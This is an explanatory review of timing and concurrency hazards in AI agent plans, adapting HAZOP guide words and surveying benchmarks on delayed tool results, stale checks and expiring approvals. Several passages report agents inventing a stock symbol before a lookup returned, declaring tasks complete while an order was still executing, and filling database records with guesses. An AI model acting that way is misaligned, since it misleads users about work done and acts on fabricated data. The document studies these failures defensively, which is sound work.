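# Timing, Concurrency and Interleaving Hazards in Multi-Step and Parallel Agent Plans

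## Guide words for timing and order, and how agents carry out plans

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task by using software tools. It may search files, run commands, query a database or change a setting, and the model chooses the next action after each result. A task can go wrong even when every action is correct on its own, because an action may start too early or too late, run too long, or happen before something it should have followed. These hazards are more likely when an agent does several things at once, or when other agents and people are changing the same files, databases and web pages.

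Industrial engineers have long looked for the same kind of trouble in written operating procedures, usually with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, trace the method's basis to the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team goes through a description of a plant or procedure piece by piece and applies a fixed list of short prompts, called guide words, to each piece. Anyone reviewing an agent's plan before it runs can use the same prompts to ask what would happen if a step came early or after the next one. How well this works depends on what the guide words mean in industrial use and on how agents execute a plan.

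### Reviewing a procedure

The reference text is the International Electrotechnical Commission's application guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). It covers procedures as well as pipes and vessels, because the "part" under study can be logical, such as a step in an operational sequence. For each part, the team works from the design intent, which is the behaviour the designer wants or specifies. Each guide word names one type of departure from that intent.

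In a procedural HAZOP, as Haugen and Rausand describe it, the team breaks the procedure into steps, defines the intention of each step, sets the boundary conditions, and applies the guide words to both. Every combination that makes sense gives a deviation. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what it could lead to, and which existing safeguards make it less likely or less severe. They record the answers in a worksheet, along with any further action and who must take it.

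Suppose an instruction reads "close the drain valve, then fill the tank". The intention of the second step is that the tank fills and stays full. Applying the guide word "before" to that step gives the deviation that filling starts while the valve is still open. An operator who misreads the instruction could cause this, and the consequence is that liquid runs down the drain. An interlock that keeps the pump off until the valve closes would be a safeguard.

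Beginners often put entries in the wrong column, such as a cause where the deviation belongs. Primatech, a process-safety firm, gives the example of a worker replacing a check valve, which lets fluid through in one direction only. The guide word "reverse" should yield "valve installed backwards", but beginners tend to write "improper maintenance", which is a cause. The same mistake is easy to make with software agents. "Model error" is a cause and "data loss" is a consequence, and neither describes what happened to the step, as "deletion ran before approval" does.

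### Early, late, before, after and too long

The seven basic guide words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. IEC lists the words for time in a separate table, which defines *early* and *late* as "relative to the clock time" and *before* and *after* as "relating to order or sequence". Haugen and Rausand explain *early* and *late* as timing that differs from the intention, and *before* and *after* as a step, or part of one, done out of sequence.

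Timing and order can go wrong independently. A backup due at midnight that starts at three in the morning is late, though all the steps may still run in the right order. If the original data is gone before the backup starts, the steps are out of order, which can happen even when the backup starts on time.

"Too long" comes from applying the basic guide word "more", a quantitative increase, to time as a parameter; it is not in IEC's table of time words. *HAZOP*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter (Borrelli, 2015), lists "too long/too late" for "more" time and "too short/too soon" for "less" time. These entries combine timing and duration, which are better kept separate for agents because a step can start on time and run for hours, or start hours late and finish at once. Here "late" refers to when a step happens and "too long" to its duration.

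IEC allows a team to add guide words to the list if the team identifies them before the examination begins. It also accepts that some combinations of guide word and property will yield no credible deviation. Nothing in the method therefore forbids adapting it to a new kind of procedure.

### How an agent carries out a plan

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, carries out a task. The agent sends the model the user's request together with its instructions. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The agent runs the command, appends the output to the earlier text, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool calls. By then the tool calls may have changed files on the user's machine, and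 those changes often matter more than the closing message.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as reasoning, acting and observing. It adds that one response from the model can contain several tool calls, all issued before the model receives any of the results.

A tool call is any request by the agent to read or change something outside the model. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calls as the only channel between an agent and the outside world. When a read returns, its value goes into the context, the running text from which the model reasons. If the file or setting then changes, the agent keeps reasoning from the old value until it reads again or another part of the system notifies it of the change.

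An agent that makes a synchronous call stops until the result is back, while an asynchronous call lets it go on before the result has returned. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two independent tasks. The agent makes the first call of one task and learns that the result is not ready yet. It can then wait, or start on the other task and come back later. The calls within each task must stay in order, so the agent has to remember which result each next step needs. Commercial products also support asynchronous calls. For example, Anthropic documents background commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, that run without blocking the conversation.

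An agent can also start subagents, which do parts of its task, often in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code has its own context window, works independently and returns only a summary. It starts in the same working directory as the main conversation, so the two agents share files unless the developer chooses to give the subagent an isolated copy of the code.

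Those files are shared state, meaning anything that more than one agent, person or program can read or change. Databases, cloud accounts, calendars and web pages are also shared state, and an isolated copy of a code folder does not separate them. Shared state makes race conditions possible, which are faults where the outcome depends on the relative timing of events that nothing keeps in order. For example, if one agent runs a test suite while another saves an edit to a file under test, whether the tests pass may depend on which agent reaches the file first, and a second run may give the opposite result.

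### Slow reasoning, fast actions

The longer an agent takes between reading and acting, the more can change in the meantime. Yuan and colleagues timed Claude Code agents running two open-weight models on five benchmarks. Model inference took 71 to 98% of the total time. On a data-analytics benchmark, calls that searched, wrote or edited files averaged about 0.07 to 0.08 seconds. Their figures imply that a single request to one of the models took roughly 7 to 12 seconds, and more than 40 when ten more agents shared the server. An edit can therefore take a hundredth as long as the model request that produced it. Lyu and colleagues note that a database transaction lasts milliseconds, while a comparable unit of agent work lasts seconds to minutes.

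Some tools are slow. In measurements by Yuan and colleagues, shell commands averaged between about one and sixteen seconds, depending on the benchmark and model, and calls that launched a subagent averaged between half a minute and fifteen minutes. In other studies, the model accounts for a smaller share of the time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts reasoning at 40 to 45% of end-to-end task time, though much of the remainder is spent starting the agent and its container. Excluding start-up, tools took on average 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another, not far from the range Yuan and colleagues found. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers ten agent applications with runs lasting from seconds to several hours, finds that components other than the language model dominate.

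The contrast therefore holds for small, quick changes, such as saving a file or altering a setting, but not for long commands or delegated work. Both cases leave timing gaps, since an agent can base a quick change on a reading that is already minutes old, or move on while a slow tool is still running.

### A plan to review

The following plan is constructed for illustration. An agent has the job of cutting the storage bill of a company that rents servers in the cloud. A storage volume is a virtual disk that a server can attach and use; volumes that no server uses still cost money. The agent proposes to:

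1. list the unused storage volumes;
2. start a backup of each;
3. wait for human approval;
4. delete the volumes;
5. report.

Meanwhile, a second agent is restoring a failed service and may attach one of the volumes on the list to do so.

A reviewer who applies the timing and order guide words in the usual way to the five steps as written might fill in a worksheet like this one.

| Step and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
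|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, early | The request for approval reaches the owner at 4 a.m. | The agent runs on another time zone | The owner approves without reading the list | Send requests in office hours only |
| 4, late | Deletion happens after the billing date | The job sat in a queue | Another month of charges | An alert ahead of the date |
| 4, before | Deletion comes before approval | The agent takes an unrelated message for consent | The company loses a volume that somebody wanted | Deletion rights that only the approver can release |
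| 2, after | The backup starts after deletion | The agent tries to free space first | Nothing is left to copy | A deletion tool that demands a backup number |
| 3, too long | The wait for approval lasts two days | The owner is on leave | Charges continue and the work stalls | A reminder, then a deputy |

The rows are sensible, and the one about deletion before approval could prevent a serious loss. But the second agent appears nowhere in the worksheet.

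A careful team might still have thought of the second agent. Haugen and Rausand reproduce an alternative list of prompts, adapted from B. Kirwan, that includes "interference effects from others", meaning other staff doing simultaneous tasks, usually in the same place. Under IEC 61882, the system description should cover interactions with other systems, and teams should consider foreseeable interventions by third parties. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) quotes the guide's warning that a study can consider only the parts that appear in the description, and that in a highly interlinked system the team may fail to follow every consequence through. A prompt about interference might remind the team of the second agent, but it would not identify which of that agent's steps to compare with which steps in the plan.

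The usual reading of the guide words depends on four assumptions, which fit a crew with a printed procedure far better than they fit this plan.

- One performer carries out the procedure. "Before" and "after" then compare a step with its neighbours on the same list, and somebody else's list does not come into it.
- The steps have one known order. IEC makes an accurate and complete description of the system a prerequisite for the study, and without a settled order there is no sequence to deviate from. An agent may revise its plan after any result. Lyu and colleagues point out that what an agent will change is often impossible to know in advance, because its plan emerges during execution.
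- A step is finished when the next one begins. The worksheet treats step 2 as though it left a usable copy of each volume behind, yet the plan only starts the backups. A deletion tool that demands a backup number may get one as soon as a backup starts.
- The world changes only through the procedure. The list from step 1 is supposed to be as true at step 4 as when the agent made it, which is why the worksheet counts a two-day wait as an expense and nothing worse. With the second agent at work, those are two days in which a volume on the list can come back into use.

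## Acting too early: tool calls whose results are still pending

The second step of the storage plan starts the backups and the fourth deletes the volumes. Whether the deletion comes too early depends on how far each backup has got. An asynchronous call passes through six stages:

1. The agent sends the request.
2. The tool accepts it, often by returning a job number.
3. The work runs, perhaps after a wait in a queue.
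4. The work ends in success, failure or cancellation.
5. The system delivers the result to the agent.
6. The agent reads it.

A step that relies on the backup can come too early at any point on this list. The service may still refuse a request it hasn't accepted. An accepted job may not have started, and a running one has copied only part of the disk. A job that has ended may have failed without the agent knowing. Even after the notice is delivered, it can sit in a queue while the model writes its next action from an older context.

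Acceptance is the easiest stage to mistake for completion, because the reply comes quickly and looks like success. Several protocols and systems define acceptance narrowly to prevent this mistake. *Flama* (2026), which describes a Python framework for building software services, covers an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Under this extension, a slow tool returns a task identifier at once, and the client keeps checking the status until the work is complete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the state "submitted" means only that the server has acknowledged receipt. The voice system in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) likewise treats acceptance as a record of successful submission, which does not imply that the work has begun.

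The later stages need the same care. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a runtime that holds finished results while the user is speaking. It records completion and delivery separately, so it can retry a failed delivery without repeating the work. In an example from *Jarvis* (2026), also about a voice assistant, a user interrupts a weather report after three words. The report was complete but the user never heard it, so the system marks a task as delivered only when the audio has played to the end. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) count a subagent's result as received once it appears in a request to the main agent's model, not when the subagent finishes or the result joins a queue.

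A tool call can also return before its effect has taken place. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested a browser tool on a page where a click scheduled a write for five seconds later. In all three trials, the tool returned its normal reply to the click before the write happened. An agent that read the stored record immediately after the reply would have found the old value.

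### A job number mistaken for a backup

In this hypothetical timeline for one volume, the backup job copies the disk piece by piece, so the volume must exist until the job finishes.

| Time | Event | Stage of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests a backup of volume A | Sent |
| 10:00:01 | The backup service returns job number 4471 | Accepted |
| 10:06:00 | The copying begins | Running |
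| 10:10:00 | The owner approves the deletion | Running |
| 10:10:05 | The agent gives 4471 as the backup number, and the deletion tool removes volume A | Running |
| 10:10:06 | The job fails because the volume has gone | Ended |
| 10:10:07 | A failure notice enters the agent's queue | Delivered |
| 10:10:30 | The agent, having reported success, reads the notice | Read |

The copying would have finished at 10:25 if left alone. The agent started the backup, waited for approval and then deleted, following the written order. The safeguard in the earlier worksheet, a deletion tool that requires a backup number, did not help because the number existed almost six minutes before the copying began.

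The tool should instead look up the job and refuse to delete unless its status is "completed". Checking only that the job has stopped running would not be enough, since failed and cancelled jobs have stopped too. The status must also be current. In experiments on repeated actions, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that a status check that missed effects still in progress was worse than no check, because agents trusted it.

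### What the next step needs

To know when a step is too early, an agent has to know what the step depends on, which is often a value. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refund that returns the identifier R42, which the agent must quote in a message to the customer. The agent cannot write that message correctly until it has the refund's result.

A call can also depend on a change made by an earlier call, even if it uses none of that call's output. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions a test in which a phone's cellular service must be on before the agent can send a message. The call that sends the message contains a recipient and some text, neither of which comes from the call that switched the service on. An agent may also need to see a result before deciding whether to act at all, as when it checks that nobody uses a volume before deleting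 it.

Under Lin and colleagues' rule, an action that depends on an earlier one may begin only after the earlier action has completed and its output, or the state it produced, is available. If the reply to a call does not confirm that the state changed, the agent must observe the new state before starting the dependent action.

One way to apply such a rule is to draw the plan as a graph. In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each node is a call, and an arrow means the later call needs an output or a state change from the earlier one. The agent issues every call with no incoming arrow, removes those calls from the graph and repeats. For two volumes, the agent would issue both backups together and the deletions in the next round.

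The method depends on having the right arrows. To train their agent, Yue and colleagues built a graph of 50,011 tools by having three language models vote on how pairs of tools relate, with a fourth to break ties. Only 43,087 of the graph's 147,503 arrows are strict requirements. The rest are conditional, so for most related pairs, whether one call has to wait for another depends on the task and can't be determined from a list of tools alone.

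Agents also need to match each result to the call that produced it, because results return in the order the work finishes and the newest message may contain outdated information. In one task by Zeng and colleagues, an agent negotiates a purchase and saves an agreement for $42, and then an offer made earlier arrives late. The agent should leave the agreement unchanged. On cases like this, nine agents averaged 40.2 out of 100 on a score that combines how an agent responds to a message with the outcome. They averaged 8.6 when the late message was a duplicate, though both averages include zeros for runs that ended before the message arrived.

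### Several calls in one turn

If a model looks up a customer's number and cancels that customer's order in the same response, it has to guess the number in the second call because it writes both calls before seeing any result. *SAP* (2026), which generates training examples of tool use, avoids this by never putting a call in the same group as one it depends on, since results become visible only after the whole group has finished.

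*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) allows dependent calls in one turn if the later call refers to the earlier result by position, for example "the identifier of the first event found by call 1". The program that executes the calls runs call 1 first, then fills in the identifier. It also orders calls whose declared reads and writes overlap, which covers some dependencies where no value passes from one call to the other.

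Commercial interfaces can be vague about the order in which tool calls run. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers encourage running same-turn calls concurrently without specifying what happens in a race or a partial failure. Others only imply, through example code, that calls run in the order written. A response that creates a folder and saves a file in it could therefore work with one executor and fail with another.

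### How agents handled delayed results

The AsyncTool benchmark tests whether agents can keep track of all this. Shi and colleagues built it from 358 single tasks in two existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the tasks so that later calls depended on earlier ones, and human annotators corrected the rewrites. The team then combined the tasks into 712 instances, 252 with two tasks and 460 with three.

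The agent makes one call per turn, and the simulated environment supplies each result after a delay. Shi and colleagues ran 19 models. This selection shows the range, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Choosing functions | Filling in parameters | Single tasks completed | Whole instances completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.22 | 84.08 | 67.14 | 38.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.08 | 78.27 | 62.05 | 32.44 |
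| GPT-5 | 92.21 | 80.11 | 60.67 | 31.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.10 | 75.32 | 56.21 | 28.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.29 | 43.69 | 12.47 | 1.26 |

Much of the fall from 96 to 38 for GPT-4.1, the best model, comes from the scoring rule, which counts an instance as complete only if all its tasks succeed. With a 67% chance of success on each task and independent failures, GPT-4.1 would complete about 36% of this mix of instances, close to its actual score. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 27%, against an actual 31%. Tasks can also fail because of mistakes unrelated to timing.

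Comparisons that vary only the delay are more informative. On two-task instances made of similar tasks, Llama 3.3 70B completed 25% when results came back immediately and 10% when they were delayed. When Shi and colleagues varied the length of the delay, GPT-4.1 completed 34.6% of instances when each delay was randomly zero or one turn, 29.5% with one or two turns, and 26.4% with a fixed two turns. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined by similar amounts. Qwen-Max was an exception, scoring 30.8% with the fixed two-turn delay and only 25.6% in the main results. Delay seems to hurt most models, but by less than the headline gap suggests.

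In one recorded error, a user asks an agent to find the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, check its current price, and then buy 20 shares at $1,320.50. The agent requests the symbol and learns that the lookup is still running. Without waiting, it asks for the price of "ATGL", a symbol it made up. The real one is "ALPH". An agent that continued this way could buy shares in the wrong company, even though each call would look well formed.

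Shi and colleagues attribute such errors to weak temporal reasoning. Lower-scoring models often made the next call in a task immediately, sometimes inventing parameters based on the result they expected. Others used a tool from one task in another, or forgot a task and declared everything complete. Some small models switched between tasks often but still scored badly.

Even in the example that Shi and colleagues present as correct, the agent stops before the order has finished. It uses the right symbol, places the share order, learns that the order is still executing, and declares all tasks completed. This is harmless in a benchmark that compares calls and final states. But a real broker can reject an order after receiving it, and the agent would already have told the user that the purchase went through.

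### Results from newer models

The models in AsyncTool date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of 2026 models measure related things, though none is a direct rerun.

Zeng and colleagues tested nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 200 tasks in which subagents did part of the work. In one setting, the main agent kept working while results reached it one at a time. In the other, it received all the results together after every subagent had stopped. Each agent attempted every task three times in each setting. Average success was 29.7% when results arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived one at a time. All nine agents did worse when results arrived one at a time, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 42.3% to 38.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 41.3% to 38.8%.

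One task was to recover a database whose most recent changes were in an encrypted log. When results were batched, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 both worked out the key, decoded the log and replayed it. In the matching runs where results arrived one by one, both opened the database before any subagent had reported, without first saving or decoding the log, and then filled in records from assumptions. Their output contained all eleven records, but at least one value was 100 when the log would have given 150. The subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either setting, so waiting for them would not have been enough to solve the task. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the delivery method caused the failure. The runs do show a 2026 model substituting a plausible guess for evidence it had not yet examined. Other runs ended before a subagent had delivered work the task required.

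Telling the three tested agents to replan after each result raised their scores for handling results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5 to 10.2% more model calls.

Lin and colleagues measured whether agents gathered the required evidence before acting, though they did not delay results. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two agent programs. On 131 tasks that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before the evidence was complete in 37.0 to 66.9% of episodes. The rate was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten model-program combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

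The agents also had the judgement to see when an action was premature. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations the same cases as written questions, asking whether a proposed action should go ahead. They answered at least 95% correctly, but completed at most 52% when they had to investigate and act themselves. A model's approval of a written plan is therefore weak evidence that it will wait when it should while carrying the plan out.

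### Placeholders that make the runtime wait

The runtime, the software that executes the model's calls, can wait for results so that the model doesn't have to. Feng and colleagues built AsyncFC around futures, which are placeholders for results that do not exist yet. Programmers have used futures since the 1970s.

In the share example, the model requests Alpha Tech's symbol. The runtime starts the lookup and immediately returns a placeholder, such as "future 1". The model can then request the price of "future 1". The runtime holds that request until the lookup returns "ALPH", then substitutes the symbol and makes the call. Meanwhile, the model can keep writing without inventing a symbol.

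Finished results enter the model's context between turns, in messages that match each placeholder with its value. If the model needs a value to continue, it can call *await_future* and wait for the result. When a call fails, the runtime cancels every call that depends on it, leaves the others running, and reports which calls failed and which it cancelled.

By default, the runtime executes tool calls one at a time, in the order the model wrote them, while the model keeps writing. Developers can let tool calls run in parallel by declaring everything each function reads (its read set) and everything it changes (its write set). The runtime then runs calls together unless one changes something that another reads or changes.

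The possible gain in speed depends on three times: the model's total writing time, the total tool time, and the longest chain of tool calls that must follow one another. In the ideal case,

speed-up = (model time + total tool time) ÷ (the longer of model time and longest chain).

A task with 30 seconds of writing, 40 seconds of tool work and a longest chain of 20 seconds takes 30 seconds instead of 70, a speed-up of 2.3 times.

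Measured gains were smaller. On 300 software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol worked 1.40 times as fast with AsyncFC and solved 79.3%, compared with 79.0% without it. GPT-4o worked 1.26 times as fast on combined web-search tasks. Feng and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any test, but some tests had 150 cases or fewer, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The experiments show that current models can work with placeholders without special training. The researchers did not count premature actions, so it is unknown how many the placeholders prevent.

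### Dependencies the placeholders miss

A placeholder preserves a dependency only when the model passes it to the next call. A message that needs cellular service contains no value from the call that turns the service on, so no placeholder links the two. AsyncFC's scheduler can still keep them in order if one call is declared to change the service and the other to read it. Without declarations, it runs all calls in sequence, which is slower but safe for calls that finish their work before returning.

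Wrong declarations are more dangerous than missing ones. Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write declarations for a set of functions and compared them with human-written ones across 1,812 pairs. The model missed a dependency in 3.8% of all pairs, which was about one in five of the pairs that had one. Task accuracy did not fall in the test that used these declarations, but a single missed dependency could matter a great deal if one of the calls deletes something.

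With futures, too, a job that has only been accepted can be treated as complete. AsyncFC treats a call as finished when its function returns. If the backup function returns job number 4471 after one second, the placeholder resolves, the runtime drops its record that the backup is reading volume A, and the deletion can go ahead. AsyncFC would miss the delayed write in Li's browser tests for the same reason. To prevent this, a developer has to wrap the tool so that it returns only when the job has succeeded, or add a separate call that waits for success and make the deletion depend on it.

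Decisions that depend on a pending result are harder to protect. Suppose the model calls a tool to check whether anybody is using volume A, receives a placeholder, and issues the deletion without first calling *await_future* to get the answer. The scheduler will run the check before the deletion, because the check reads the volume's state and the deletion changes it. But if the check finds that the volume is in use, the call has still succeeded, so nothing cancels the deletion.

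## Acting on a check that is no longer true

Even if the agent waits for the check on volume A, and the check correctly finds that nobody is using the volume, that result may be out of date when the deletion runs. Programmers met this problem in file systems long before AI agents existed. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces descriptions of it to two research projects of the 1970s.

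The standard example is a program that runs with full administrative rights and saves data for an ordinary user. It should write only to files that the user could change, so it first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file with a given name. If so, it opens the file with that name and writes to it. But the operating system looks the name up afresh each time, folder by folder. If somebody renames a folder or replaces the file between the check and the opening, the program checks one file and writes to another. Both calls succeed, so no error appears.

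A stale check is one whose result was true when the check was made but is false when acted on. In software, the resulting fault is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, and the time between the check and the action is called the window.

Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for such a flaw to cause trouble. The program must contain a window, and somebody outside the program must be able to change what the check established. Reading the code can reveal a window, but whether anyone can interfere depends on the machine and on who has access to its folders. Their analysis tool looked only for windows and left the rest to a human analyst. It reported 24 possible windows in the mail program sendmail. Similarly, a reviewer of the storage plan can see the window in the written steps but can't see the second agent there.

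One remedy is to use a more stable reference. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, which points directly to the file. If the program makes both its check and its change through the descriptor, renaming a folder cannot redirect it to another file. The descriptor does not prevent somebody from altering the file's contents, though.

### When a change matters

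Most changes during a window are harmless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a condition for the harmful ones in their study of agents that operate web browsers. Let *s_c* be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, *s_u* the state when the agent acts, and *a* the action. A flaw occurs when

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

Bind(*a*, *s*) is the concrete element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A change in state therefore matters only if it makes the same action refer to a different element or value. For example, an agent may choose to click the point on the screen where it sees an article link. If an advertisement loads over the link before the click, the same click opens the advertisement.

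How the condition applies depends on how fully the action is described. The description of a step should include the facts that made the step acceptable, as well as its target. "Delete volume A" names only the target, which is the same disk before and after the second agent attaches it, so on a literal reading nothing has gone wrong. But the agent chose to delete volume A because nobody was using it, and that is no longer true. Jiang and colleagues include such a fact when they apply the condition to an agent that buys a ticket because it costs less than $600. If the price rises, the "buy" button is the same, but the purchase no longer meets the user's limit.

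### How the length of the window matters

Suppose relevant changes arrive independently at a steady average rate *r*. Divide a window of length *w* into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about *rw*/*n* of containing a change, so the chance that every slice passes without one is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rw*). The chance of at least one change is therefore

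P = 1 − exp(−*rw*).

With one relevant change every ten minutes on average, the formula gives:

| Window | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 1.7 seconds | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7% |
| 3 minutes | 26% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% |
| 2 hours | over 99.99% |

For short windows, the risk is almost proportional to the length, so halving the window roughly halves the risk. Shortening a long window helps little until its length approaches the average time between changes, which is ten minutes here. For example, a change is almost as likely when an owner takes one hour to approve a plan as when they take two.

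The risk also grows with the number of things an agent relies on, because the rates at which they change add up. Suppose the storage plan lists 40 volumes, and each comes back into use once every 30 days on average. During a two-day wait for approval, any particular volume has a 6% chance of coming back into use, and the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 93%.

Real changes are rarely so regular. After weeks without changes, a service might fail and lead somebody to attach several volumes within a minute. Some conditions also change back. If a condition switches between true and false at rate *r* in both directions, the chance that it differs from the check's result after time *w* is ½(1 − exp(−2*rw*)). This approaches 50% as *w* grows, so the agent can infer almost nothing about the condition's present state from an old check.

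### Approvals that expire before use

Human approval is also a check. In the storage plan, its window begins when the agent lists the volumes, not when the owner approves their deletion. If the owner opens the request two days later and approves it one second before the deletion, they are still relying on the information from two days ago.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in this way when nobody is trying to interfere. They used simulators of five systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to computers. In each, a controller proposes an adjustment, an approver accepts or rejects it, and the system applies it later. The approver was a fixed rule, such as a limit of 10% on lost data packets. They applied the rule again to each approved action, using the state recorded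 eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions no longer passed.

Shraga and colleagues also counted changes in both directions, including rejected actions that later became acceptable. In two systems, the verdict had changed in about 48% of cases after one step, and that figure hardly moved afterward. A condition that switches back and forth quickly would produce this pattern, although they caution that the curves do not establish the cause. In a third system, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A step can represent a different length of time in each simulator, so the systems are not directly comparable. The results show that an approval's age is a poor guide to whether it still holds unless one also knows how quickly the underlying conditions change.

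Shraga and colleagues therefore built a filter that estimates how long each approval will last. It divides the distance from the limit by the recent average change per step. If packet loss is 7%, the limit is 10%, and loss has lately moved by half a percentage point per step, the filter estimates that the approval will last six steps. If an action would take effect after eight steps, the system uses a fallback instead. With this filter, expired approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%.

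A fixed expiry time is simpler but can reduce performance. Shraga and colleagues compared safety with performance only in the sensor network, where rejecting every approval beyond a fixed age lowered the average score from −960 to −1200. Their filter kept the score at −960 and let no expired approvals through. However, the filter relies on an estimate and can miss a sudden jump. It also needs a quantity that moves gradually towards a limit. A storage volume goes from unused to attached in one step, so a trend cannot replace a fresh check.

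These experiments did not involve human approvers. In a separate test, four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, acted as approvers for the sensor network. Of the actions they approved, 11.5% to 36.8% were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include actions that the models should have rejected at the start, so they don't measure only approvals that expired.

Shraga and colleagues propose attaching a "freshness contract" to every approval. It records what the approver checked and when, sets a rule for expiry or rechecking, and names a fallback. For *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a runtime that enforces similar terms. It ties each approval to the state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single use. In their example, a company approves an invoice payment and then blocklists the vendor. This changes the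 state of the task, so the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

Developers still have to decide which changes should cancel an approval. If every change in the cloud account cancelled it, the owner would have to approve the storage plan repeatedly. If only changes to the plan's text did, the approval would still stand after the second agent attached a volume. A better approval for this plan would name each volume, record that it was unattached at a stated time, and lapse for any volume attached since then.

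### A current requirement and an outdated plan

Rereading the latest information does not help if the agent then follows a plan based on older information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a case in which a planner saves a plan to ship an order and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, which now includes the cancellation. It still ships the order, following a plan that nobody has revised since the requirement changed.

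Their system, PlanFence, stores with each plan the identifiers of the exact versions used to write it. Before a protected action, it compares three versions of each input:

1. the version behind the plan;
2. the version the acting agent holds;
3. the version its owner holds now.

The action goes ahead only if all three match. Otherwise, PlanFence fetches any newer version the agent lacks and requests a new plan, then repeats the comparison. If the versions still differ, it blocks the action.

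Chen and colleagues tested this in 30 workflows involving reservations, orders and software deployment, with five agents in each. They changed a requirement between planning and action. When the system checked only that the agent held the latest requirement, the agent acted on the outdated plan in all 30 workflows. With PlanFence, all 30 ended correctly. The researchers inserted a change every time, so the results don't measure how often changes occur. PlanFence checks only the inputs the developer has declared, and a requirement can still change between the owner's last reply and the action.

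### How common the windows are

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how many ordinary agent tasks contain a window. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office environments. They removed tasks about malicious instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, and named the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. Finding a free hour in a calendar and then booking a meeting would qualify, because somebody else might take the hour first.

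By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. Windows are common in tasks of this kind, at least when an agent carries them out in several calls. The label means only that a change could cause trouble. Lilienthal and Hong did not measure how often the emails, calendars or accounts would change in practice.

The researchers then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model. The first rewrote the user's request to encourage safer plans, for example by telling the agent to confirm the state immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53. The requests were already so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.

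The second defence was an automatic monitor. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled every ordered pair of tools that might form a risky check and use. When an agent was about to complete such a pair, the monitor stopped the call and alerted the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent generated itself. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively at separating vulnerable from safe sequences, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these results to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions. The descriptions do not include the user's request, and whether a calendar reading matters to the next call depends on that request.

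The third defence combined two tools into one, so that the second operation ran directly after the first without another round of model reasoning. In the messaging environment, this cut the average window from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If a relevant change happened once every ten minutes, the chance of one falling in the window would drop from 0.3% to about 0.01%. Combining tools works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two operations. It can't remove a wait for human approval or a judgement the model must make after reading the first result.

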